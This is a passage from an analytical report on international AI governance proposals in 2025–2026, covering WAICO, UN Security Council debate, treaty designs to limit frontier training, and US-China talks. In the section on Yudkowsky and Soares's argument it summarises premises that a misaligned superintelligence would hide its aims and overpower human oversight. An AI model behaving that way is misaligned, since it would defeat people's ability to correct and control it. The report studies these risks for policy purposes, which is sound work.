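At the same conference, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). A year later, on 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body, based in Shanghai and meant to promote cooperation and keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair". The signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026).

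By November the organisation had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to approve the agreement, as EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported. The organisation was not yet fully operational. China wants it to focus on practical partnerships and on building capacity in the Global South.

WAICO is not a UN agency, and its 38 members make up only about a fifth of the UN's membership. This is hard to reconcile with China's argument that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. Guterres, who attended the signing, seemed unconcerned and called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative that President Xi Jinping had proposed in 2023. WAICO could complement the UN by providing training and equipment, which the panel and the Dialogue cannot do. It could also compete with the UN if its members start to write their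 own standards.

### The World Internet Conference report

The report by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge is a more detailed plan for a UN-centred system. A programme of the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, published it in November 2025. The writing group came from Chinese institutions, and the contributors included Chinese companies such as Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax, as well as academics from Britain, Germany and Brazil.

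The proposed platform would have a mandate from the General Assembly and build on the UN's existing technology office. It would coordinate UN agencies, set standards and have some oversight powers, and conventions would gradually add binding duties for states. Experts would handle routine problems, while risks that could affect whole societies would go to senior officials or heads of government.

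An appendix lists 25 mechanisms, each with a problem it addresses and precedents from other fields. These are the ones that bear most directly on frontier AI:

| Problem | Proposed mechanism | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators lack tools to test models | Shared testing platforms, benchmark data and risk-assessment tools | World Health Organization (WHO) rules on reporting epidemics |
| Countries classify risks differently | Agreed risk categories | The international scale for nuclear events |
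| Outsiders cannot see inside frontier models | Evaluation of high-risk models, with reporting across borders | Nuclear inspections and the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents |
| AI might escape human control | Multilateral talks to reach a consensus on the risk | The biological and chemical weapons conventions |
| A few actors control computing power, data and chips | International coordination in managing them | World Trade Organization rules; shipping and aviation standards |
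| No country can handle an extreme emergency alone | Rapid joint action, such as suspending experiments, halting a model's deployment or freezing funds | The WHO's emergency committee |
| States lose little by breaking promises | Regular public assessment of each state's compliance | World Trade Organization policy reviews |
| Poorer states bear duties without influence | Duties that depend on a state's development and technical capacity | The UN climate convention |

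The emergency mechanism goes furthest beyond China's official plan, because it would let several countries act together to stop a model. However, its precedent is weak, because the WHO's emergency committee gives advice and no state has to follow the resulting recommendations. The proposal on loss of control has less substance, since it offers talks and takes one of its precedents from the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

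It is unclear whether the Chinese government would accept the duties that the last mechanism in the table would give it. The climate convention treats China as a developing country, with lighter duties than the United States. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh want leading developers to be responsible for assessing frontier models, which would put China in the group with the heaviest duties.

### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

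The fifteen-member Security Council is the only UN body that can impose duties on every state. On 23 September 2026 it held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France, which held the presidency that month, argued that the subject falls within the Council's responsibility for peace and security because AI makes it easier to acquire harmful expertise in cyber operations, biology and chemistry.

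Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports what the four speakers from outside government requested at the meeting.

Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident, a shared system for reporting incidents, and international agreements promoting AI that is safe by design. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that Bengio also called for frontier AI to require a licence. He said of the companies, "They’ve told us they would slow down if they could. They can," and rejected their argument that competition leaves them no choice.

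Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, fast incident reporting, and secure channels for governments and operators of critical infrastructure to share warnings. He argued that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can keep it safe. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes him telling the Council that the biggest decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone".

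Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to evaluate frontier AI and verify each other's commitments, and global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control. States would notify each other of incidents that matter for global security.

Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, called for a requirement that companies share full records of what their agents did in such incidents. He worried more than the others about power concentrating in a few companies and countries, and wanted wider use of open-source AI.

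All four therefore wanted some form of incident reporting. China's plan also calls for countries to share information about threats, so incidents are a plausible subject for a first universal agreement.

The two leading AI powers gave opposite responses. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, spoke against global governance. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for a global framework with broad support and wanted the UN to be the main channel for this governance, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). He asked for better regulation and emergency response, and for humans to keep the final decision in military uses of AI. He also defended each country's right to choose its AI suppliers and criticised exclusive "small circles" that force states to take sides, apparently referring to American technology alliances. In Xinhua's account, Fu did not propose any limit on AI development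 or any way to check what developers do.

Britain, another permanent member of the Council, used the General Assembly that month to promote its plan for standards through the G20. It evidently expects more from a smaller forum, despite its veto in the Council.

### The leaders' Call for Control and the Bridgetown summit

Two days before the Council met, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a joint appeal. The text, which the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives in full, has three requests:

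- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts who have enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that all regions have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore a new institution that would set standards, make verification possible and bring governments together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

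The 22 original signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. Stubb signed alongside Finland's prime minister, and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. The other leaders and foreign ministers represented Norway, Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. By the next day, 21 countries supported the call, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

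The third request is the most ambitious, since few official texts have mentioned an institution that could verify compliance, but the leaders only asked UN members to "explore" it. The first request is also weaker than the word "mandatory" suggests, because the leaders addressed it to companies and did not ask legislators to make testing compulsory. No permanent member of the Security Council signed at the launch. Still, the list of signatories shows that interest in a universal body extends beyond China's partners and beyond Europe. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, supported both this call and WAICO.

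Guterres took up the idea on 23 November, at an AI safety summit that the UN and Barbados hosted in Bridgetown. He asked UN members to start talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), the framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, transparency requirements and independent oversight of advanced models, with help for countries that cannot apply these on their own. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that he wanted it finished within a year.

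Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados wanted more direct protection. She agreed that a developer should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government's power to cut off a company's models in an emergency should be "a condition of the sale". A small state could demand these terms without waiting for a treaty, but a developer might refuse to sell there. Developers would find it harder to refuse a large group of small states demanding the same terms. Cutting off access would not stop an agent attacking from abroad, so Barbados would still depend on rules in the developer's own country.

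The summit's participants also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. French President Emmanuel Macron told them by video that 18 heads of state and government had signed the Paris Call, and argued that companies should have to accept its principles to access markets.

### Speed, the veto and China's motives

Universal bodies are slow. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, wrote after an earlier Security Council debate on AI that many UN procedures date from the era of telegrams. The panel's first full report will arrive 21 months after Resolution 79/325 passed in August 2025. Guterres wants a framework by late 2027, but he leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to push for it.

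The UN system has moved faster after a shock. The International Atomic Energy Agency's members adopted the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents in September 1986, five months after Chernobyl. That is an encouraging precedent for reporting AI incidents, but less so for limiting AI development, because notification requires very little of a state. It also took a disaster to bring about the convention. Four months after the Hugging Face break-in, Guterres was still asking governments to begin discussions.

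The veto is a harder problem because any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can block a binding Security Council resolution, and two of them host most of the leading AI developers. Council members disagreed in 2025 over whether to govern AI centrally or leave it to national frameworks, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*.

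The General Assembly can avoid the veto by starting treaty negotiations without the Security Council's consent. It did so for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which 122 states voted to adopt but no nuclear-armed state has joined. An AI treaty made the same way could have more than a hundred parties and still not cover any leading developer.

When the permanent members agree, however, the Council can act faster than states can negotiate a treaty. In 2004 it unanimously required every state to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. Amodei's proposed ban on using AI for biological weapons could follow that model, because no permanent member gains from terrorists having such weapons. A cap on AI capabilities is much less likely to pass, because each of the two main powers would suspect that it helped the other.

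Critics also see China's plan as a bid for influence. China proposed WAICO, hosts it and was the first to ratify its agreement. The plan's support for open-source technology helps Chinese developers, who make the best open-weight models. Fu's criticism of small circles also fits China's interest in ending export controls on chips. Developing countries that accept Chinese training and infrastructure may later find it hard to switch suppliers or vote against China on standards.

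Supporters can reply that the United States is doing much the same with its AI export packages, and that an offer can serve China's interests and still be useful to Laos or Kenya. Most international organisations began with a powerful sponsor, and the UN has its headquarters in New York. These points answer the complaint about China's motives better than the complaint about the plan's substance. China would give up very little under the plan, and no Chinese developer was on the published lists of Paris Call signatories. China could show that it wants more than influence by letting foreign evaluators test its most capable models before release, under rules that other countries had helped to write.

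## The case for a binding agreement that limits AI development

A government could sign the Paris Call, adopt the standards that Britain wants and send ministers to the UN's Global Dialogue, and a company on its territory could still legally train an AI system that nobody can control. Supporters of a binding limit see this as the main fault in what governments have agreed so far. Unenforced promises are not enough if someone could build such a system soon, because a single developer that ignores its promises could cause a disaster.

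Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make this case in detail in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody else did, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up. A limit therefore has to cover every country that could build frontier AI. It also has to take effect before a dangerous system exists, because nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous ability. Once such a model existed, governments would have to control everyone who ran it as well as everyone who trained a new one.

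Scher and colleagues add that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, while the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against far less likely accidents. These estimates are opinions about an event with no precedent, so they are weak evidence for any particular number, but the argument requires only that the risk be too large to ignore.

Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, made the same demand on the day the Security Council discussed frontier AI. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) calls on states to prohibit superintelligence now "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

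### Red lines, audits and a single laboratory

In September 2025, scientists and politicians published the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), which asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "clear and verifiable red lines" with "robust enforcement mechanisms". Because a red line names the harm directly, voters can understand it without knowing how companies train models. But the call leaves governments to choose the lines, the institution and the penalties. Less than four weeks before the deadline, they have not reached such an agreement.

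Most other designs use training compute as the trigger, because officials can count chips and operations more easily than they can recognise a dangerous ability. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and found thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. Even the highest is a tenth of the threshold in the 2023 US executive order. The ten-thousandfold range shows how little anyone knows about the scale at which a model becomes dangerous.

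Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which a network of AI safety institutes would set the size threshold above which models are examined. Public testers would examine these models at intervals during training, with access to their inner workings, and accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and risk management. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, the state would have to make the developer pause. Scholefield and colleagues consider American and Chinese membership essential and would ideally include military models.

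The institutes would have to be convinced that a model is safe enough, but tests can't show that it lacks a dangerous ability. Britain's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A strict institute might therefore approve nothing, which would turn the treaty into a ban, while a lenient one would approve anything that passed the available tests, which is close to what companies already do.

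In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at all mental tasks). The consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and member states would ban such work everywhere else. A related paper by Miotti and Akash Wasil set the limit at 10^24 operations, according to Scholefield and colleagues. A single developer would have no competitors to race, but the leading countries would have to give up their own companies' frontier work, and the consortium could become extremely powerful. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would make no exception for an international laboratory.

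### A halt led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues propose banning all new training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so the ban would cover new models far less advanced than today's best. People could keep using existing models.

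Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs about 10^15 operations per second in practice, 16 of them would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one.

The most unusual part of the design is a ban on some research. If training keeps getting more efficient at its recent rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^24 in a little over four years, and a fixed compute limit would stop working. Scher and colleagues would therefore prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification, with exceptions for specialised systems such as self-driving cars. They admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea".

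An executive council would run the agreement. The United States and China would be its first members, and it could admit other powerful states. Penalties would start with diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions and could rise to disrupting a project by other means, which could include sabotage or force. Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, would rely more on an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. AI chips would report their use directly to the agency, and member states would write the limits they agreed with it into law.

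In November 2025, Scher and colleagues believed their agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it then, but they warned that limits on training would not be enough once AI could automate much of AI research. According to the *Pacing the Frontier* statement of July 2026, the leading companies believe they could be close to that point. The agreement may therefore already need controls on how people run existing models, which would be more intrusive.

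### Plan A

Other supporters of a binding deal expect that a long halt would collapse. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published its alternative in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes this "Plan A" as a scenario in which the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, which the group recommends but does not predict.

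*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* (2026) describes the main steps:

1. Each country declares its AI computing infrastructure.
2. All new training stops while governments negotiate.
3. Training resumes under "total research transparency". Frontier developers publish their algorithms but keep model weights secure.
4. Governments watch one another's research and ban practices that they agree are unsafe.
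5. The United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, and China builds its own in Canada. If the deal ends, each owner destroys its data centres before the rival next door can seize them.

The group calls the last step "mutually assured compute destruction". It is meant to stop either side from using the computing power built up during the deal to race faster afterwards.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* (2026), written by a Plan A co-author, gives two reasons why continued progress might be safer than a halt. Researchers can learn more about dangerous AI by studying capable models, and those models can help with safety work. The article also cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. The co-author puts the chance of a "great future" at 95% under a well-executed Plan A, 50%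 under a crude ten-year compute cap and 20% with no slowdown. These probabilities are one advocate's guesses, and the 95% figure assumes good execution, which is the most doubtful part.

A critical review, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), found that the plan has no procedure for deciding what to ban. In the scenario, a dispute over a Chinese discovery ends with the two presidents threatening and yelling at each other. A government would hesitate to let its main rival cripple its economy without knowing how they would settle disagreements. One of the plan's writers replied that even this loose arrangement would improve on the present, and that the group would accept a better procedure if someone proposed one. The review's argument is stronger, because the two governments would want to see such a procedure more than anything else before signing. Scher and colleagues propose a council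 of two, which would at least settle who decides but could deadlock.

Dean and Larsen, who helped write the plan, proposed a more modest step in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (November 2026). Companies would disclose how they use their compute and move much of it away from research that makes models more capable. In the paper's example, that research's share of compute falls from 66% to 20%.

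| Design | Trigger | What it prohibits | Institution | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red lines agreement (2025 call) | An AI use or behaviour that crosses an agreed line | Left to governments | None named | Enforcement required, but no penalty named |
| Multinational AGI Consortium (2023) | Development of advanced AI; above 10^24 operations in a related paper | Development by anyone else | One joint laboratory | Members enforce the ban; no penalty named |
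| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (2025) | Training above a compute threshold set by safety institutes | Continuing with a model whose risk the institutes find unacceptable | Network of AI safety institutes | The state makes the developer pause; no penalty named for states |
| Halt led by the US and China (2025) | Training above 10^22 operations; certain research at any scale | Training above 10^24 operations; research towards superintelligence | Executive council and a technical body | Sanctions, rising to disruption of the project |
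| Plan A (2026) | A practice that other states consider unsafe | At first all new training, then whatever states agree to ban | National regulators and a consortium of states | Destruction of both sides' new data centres |

### A broad treaty first, and limits later

Any of these designs would take a long time to negotiate in full. Under a framework convention, states first sign a broad treaty that sets a goal, general duties and regular meetings, and later add protocols with specific obligations. A state that accepts the goal but doubts a particular limit can still join at the start.

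The time between the stages varies widely. States agreed on the ozone protocol about two and a half years after its convention, and it took effect in 1989. The UN adopted its climate convention in 1992, but the first protocol with binding cuts took effect only in 2005, without the United States.

Scholefield and colleagues describe two proposals of this kind for AI. The legal scholars Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos worry that a broad convention would stay vague, so they propose that the first treaty should list the planned protocols, set dates for negotiating them, and establish the institution and the means of verification. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest nine possible protocols. Under their proposal, only a joint international laboratory could develop AI above a "tolerable" level of risk, and nobody could go beyond an "unacceptable" level until adequate safeguards existed.

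The Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention on AI is the first legally binding international treaty on the subject. States that join must ensure that public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also assess and reduce risks to all three, give people a way to seek redress, and consider banning uses that are incompatible with human rights. For other companies, each state can apply the same duties or take other suitable measures. The first signatories included the United States, Britain, the EU and Israel, but signing alone does not bind them to these duties. The convention needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, to enter into force, and a year after it opened for signature no signatory had ratified it.

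The convention does not limit frontier development, because it covers only AI's effects on people's rights. It excludes national defence and lets states exempt activities that protect national security. It also mostly excludes research on systems that are not yet in use, although a loss of control could happen during training or testing. A later protocol could add limits on capability, but China took no part in the drafting and would need an invitation to join.

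### When the limits would end

Before governments accept a limit, they will want to know how long it will last. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers an agreement, signed by China and the members of NATO, that limits compute. The limit would rise in stages as the world became better prepared for rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. A good condition for raising it would track the level of risk, leave states enough sovereignty, be easy to verify and have worked in earlier treaties. Finke ranks these criteria in that order.

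No condition for ending the limits does well on all four criteria. A fixed end date is easy to verify but unrelated to the danger, and developers could spend the last months preparing to race. A period without AI incidents is weak evidence of safety because the models in use would still be limited, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident on purpose. Progress in safety research tracks the danger best, but experts don't agree on how much progress would be enough.

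Finke proposes imposing the limits immediately and working out the exit conditions while the limits are in force. A new organisation would have five years to propose the conditions. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A state could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because that is the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre, so members could respond if an outsider suddenly started to catch up.

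The closest precedent may be START, the 1991 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their long-range nuclear forces. Like the proposed AI agreement, START combined detailed technical limits with verification.

| | START | Finke's AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| First term | 15 years | 5 years |
| Extension | 5 years | 2 years |
| Notice of withdrawal | 6 months | 4 months |
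| Grounds for withdrawal | Extraordinary events that endanger a state's supreme interests | Extraordinary events |
| Condition for lifting the limits | None | Proposed by a new organisation, agreed by the parties |

None of the treaties Finke surveyed defines when it has achieved its purpose and can end. New START, a later successor to START, has expired after one extension and a Russian suspension.

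The rule for ending the agreement probably matters more than its length in years. If the agreement expires unless everyone extends it, a government that expects to win the race can end it by refusing. But requiring everyone's consent to lift the limits would let a government that is behind keep them after the danger has passed. Scher and colleagues lean towards accepting the second risk. They would keep the halt until research on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend, had a record of success over several years. They accept that this could take decades.

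### From the risk to the treaty

The best-known argument for a treaty comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In August 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, used it to test a method for judging whether decision-makers understand a safety argument. They divided its claim about the risk into four premises:

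1. Developers can reach superintelligence with current techniques.
2. Systems trained this way will not be aligned with human survival, because developers can neither specify nor inspect their goals.
3. A misaligned superintelligence would overpower human oversight.
4. The first lethal failure would be final, and the system would hide its aims until people had already lost control.

Together these imply that building superintelligence with current techniques would cause a catastrophe. A government deciding whether to sign a treaty needs two more premises:

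5. A treaty is the best way to prevent the catastrophe.
6. States must adopt the treaty now.

Barrett and colleagues found that the book argues the last two "far less fully". They also had doubts about the others. For example, capability has grown with compute so far, but the trend may not continue to superintelligence. They suspected that nobody could answer every serious objection.

But the case for acting doesn't require certainty. Suppose someone gives the first premise a 60% chance, and each of the next three a 60% chance if the ones before it are true. The chance that all four are true is then 13%, which is still above the 10% that Scher and colleagues call unacceptable. Moderate doubts about the risk therefore weaken the case less than doubts about the remedy.

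Scher and colleagues do more to support the fifth premise. They argue that defences may come too late or never work against some threats, such as biological weapons. Using AI to solve alignment would mean relying on AI systems before anyone knew how to align them. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, reject an arms-control-style deal and want the two countries only to exchange technical practices on shared risks such as cyberattacks. Supporters of a treaty could accept such an exchange as a first step, since Scher and colleagues' staged plan begins with transparency and confidence-building.

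On the sixth premise, Yudkowsky and Soares's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would prohibit activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence, because nobody knows how much more progress it would take to get there. Scher and colleagues add that delay lets AI chips spread to more places and gives states time to build secret facilities. These are good reasons to draft a treaty and start tracking chips now, but the case for an immediate halt is weaker. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns that starting a slowdown too early or running it badly can use up political support while chips accumulate, which would make a later race faster.

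### Lost benefits and concentrated power

According to Barrett and colleagues, wrongly refusing to sign the treaty could end in extinction, while wrongly halting AI development would give up economic, medical and scientific benefits and could leave a country behind any rival that stayed out or cheated. They note that a government could later reverse either decision by withdrawing or signing. But if the fourth premise is true, it may be too late to sign after the first serious failure.

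Supporters reply that a limit would still leave large benefits. Kokotajlo argued in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) that the economy could double in size every year even under Plan A. That forecast depends on AI continuing to improve, so it does not support a long halt. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would mean giving up useful capabilities, ending the American lead, and hurting industry and financial markets. If better AI would have cured serious diseases, some people would also die because of the delay. They answer that extinction would be far worse, which is convincing if the risk of extinction is anywhere near 10% but much less so if it is tiny.

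The other main objection is that a limit would give governments too much power. To enforce one, they would have to track chips and monitor training and researchers, and an authoritarian government could misuse these powers. Scher and colleagues concede this but consider the alternative worse, because between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence. They propose reducing the danger through narrow legal powers, multilateral control and transparency.

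*Is it Actually a Deal?* applies this objection to Plan A, under which governments could physically read most of what people and businesses do with AI. According to the review, computing power equal to 100,000 H100 chips would come with a promise not to store consumers' data, while up to 100 billion chips' worth would have no such protection. The plan's writer replied that surveillance would be even worse in a race. The writer also said the plan would still work with a much larger private share of computing power and without its ban on advanced open-weight models. If so, a limit on AI development needs much less surveillance than Plan A proposes.

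The designs also distribute power differently. A single consortium would hold all frontier AI, and Finke expects that it could become powerful relative to any one member state. Plan A would spread frontier AI among dozens of companies in several countries. Under Scher and colleagues' agreement, nobody would have superintelligence, but two governments would at first decide when to allow it.

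## Who has to take part: two powers, a group of allies, or every state

Under the halt that Scher and colleagues propose, the United States and China would at first write the rules for everyone. Guterres wants the whole UN to negotiate rules for AI, while the Trump administration prefers to work with partners it chooses. Fewer parties usually reach agreement faster, because each extra government brings demands that the others have to meet or bargain over. But a state left out has made no commitments, and it may host the next frontier developer or suffer a cyberattack or an epidemic that the parties did too little to prevent.

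How many states have to take part depends on the agreement. Two governments can warn each other about incidents whether or not anyone else joins. A limit on training fails as soon as one capable state ignores it, and rules against misusing models that anyone can download need nearly every state to take part.

### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their governments' first talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but issued no joint statement. The US reported that it had raised China's misuse of AI, and China reported that it had objected to American restrictions and wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. That November in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts, which makes it firmer than most of what followed.

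AI returned to the agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Fudan University (2026) wrote that the visit brought AI into a "more pragmatic framework" for dialogue between the two countries. DigiChina's forum of specialists, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, was more doubtful about the newly announced consultation channels.

In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that China's commerce ministry called the talks the countries' first dialogue on AI. The two countries had already discussed AI in Geneva, though the ministry may have meant the first dialogue with the current U.S. administration.

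The two presidents then described their positions differently. On the morning of 24 September, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. Hours later, Xi stood next to him at the White House and said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

Late on 25 September, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a US-China "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which would meet by November, and a communication channel for incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The next day, both governments confirmed the channel and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The fact sheet does not define "incident". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and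 incident channel* (Stan, 2026) also quotes Kratsios warning that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

Bessent also expected the United States and China to use the November meeting to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, two days before the leaders met, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

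Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails", while Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) quotes Trump as saying "joint guardrails". Neither phrase came with details. Bessent later told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026). Voice of America found no written statement released after the talks that mentioned this agreement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) adds that neither side explained how the agreement would work.

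| Meeting | American account | Chinese account | In writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Talks on AI risks; concern about Chinese misuse | Objections to American restrictions; the UN as main channel | Separate accounts, no agreed result |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same | Both governments' accounts |
| Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and an incident channel | An incident channel; Xi also calls for human control of AI | Both governments announced the channel; a White House fact sheet describes the dialogue |
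| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Some guardrails; humans take part in military decisions made with AI | AI stays "always under human control" | Nothing on military decisions |

After two and a half years, the written results are one sentence about nuclear weapons, a dialogue, and a channel whose use nobody has defined. None of these limits what developers in either country may build.

The record supports the claim that two parties can move quickly. About a week passed between Bessent's proposal to He and the announcement of the channel, although a text this short is quick to agree on.

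Supporters of the two-power route can also point to the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in August 1967. Other states then bargained for two improvements, help with civilian nuclear energy and a promise of disarmament talks, and the treaty opened for signature in 1968. However, France and China, which already had nuclear weapons, stayed out until 1992. An AI agreement would fail if a capable developer stayed outside it for that long.

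### The allied route

A group of allies doesn't have to overcome distrust between rivals, and its members already share intelligence, technology and often laws. The largest such project on AI is Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025. Jacob Helberg, the official in charge, described it to the Hudson Institute as an "economic security coalition". The Washington think tank ITIF (2026) counted seven signatories at the launch and 25 by August 2026. The EU joined in June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

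On 15 November, four days before the Shenzhen meeting, ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States. The declaration protects two kinds of asset, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). Sensitive technologies are goods, software, materials and know-how whose theft or transfer could give a hostile actor a military, intelligence or economic advantage. Critical infrastructure includes the ports, energy grids, communications networks and digital platforms that AI supply chains depend on.

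The signatories proposed five working groups:

- policies that favour innovation
- the use of AI in important industries
- cooperation across the AI supply chain
- safe harbours and hubs for supply-chain security
- AI security and resilience

The declaration creates no treaty obligations, tariffs or trade bans (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026). In March the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of it Congress had approved or the department had spent (*Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026).

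Very little of this is about safety in the sense of the 2023 statement. The declaration's definitions cover theft, disruption and hostile control, but not a model that escapes from its own developer. Pax Silica's members have also moved away from regulation. In June nearly three dozen countries signed a separate declaration under the initiative, committing to pro-growth policies over strict rules for AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Still, protection against theft has some safety value, because someone who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards.

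The Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, came closer to the subject when their home affairs and security ministers met in Sydney on 25–26 August 2026. Their communiqué, reproduced in full in the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026), has three short paragraphs on AI. The ministers committed to work with industry on "timely access to frontier models", discussed which characteristics of a model might warrant more government scrutiny, and compared lessons from national emergency exercises.

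The other four governments were probably concerned about access, because an American directive had cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models two months earlier. The discussion of characteristics could become a shared trigger for closer checks, which is more than Pax Silica offers. But the ministers published no list of characteristics, and the communiqué attributes the national security risk only to "malicious actors" using AI, without mentioning loss of control.

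### Whether securing supply chains helps safety cooperation
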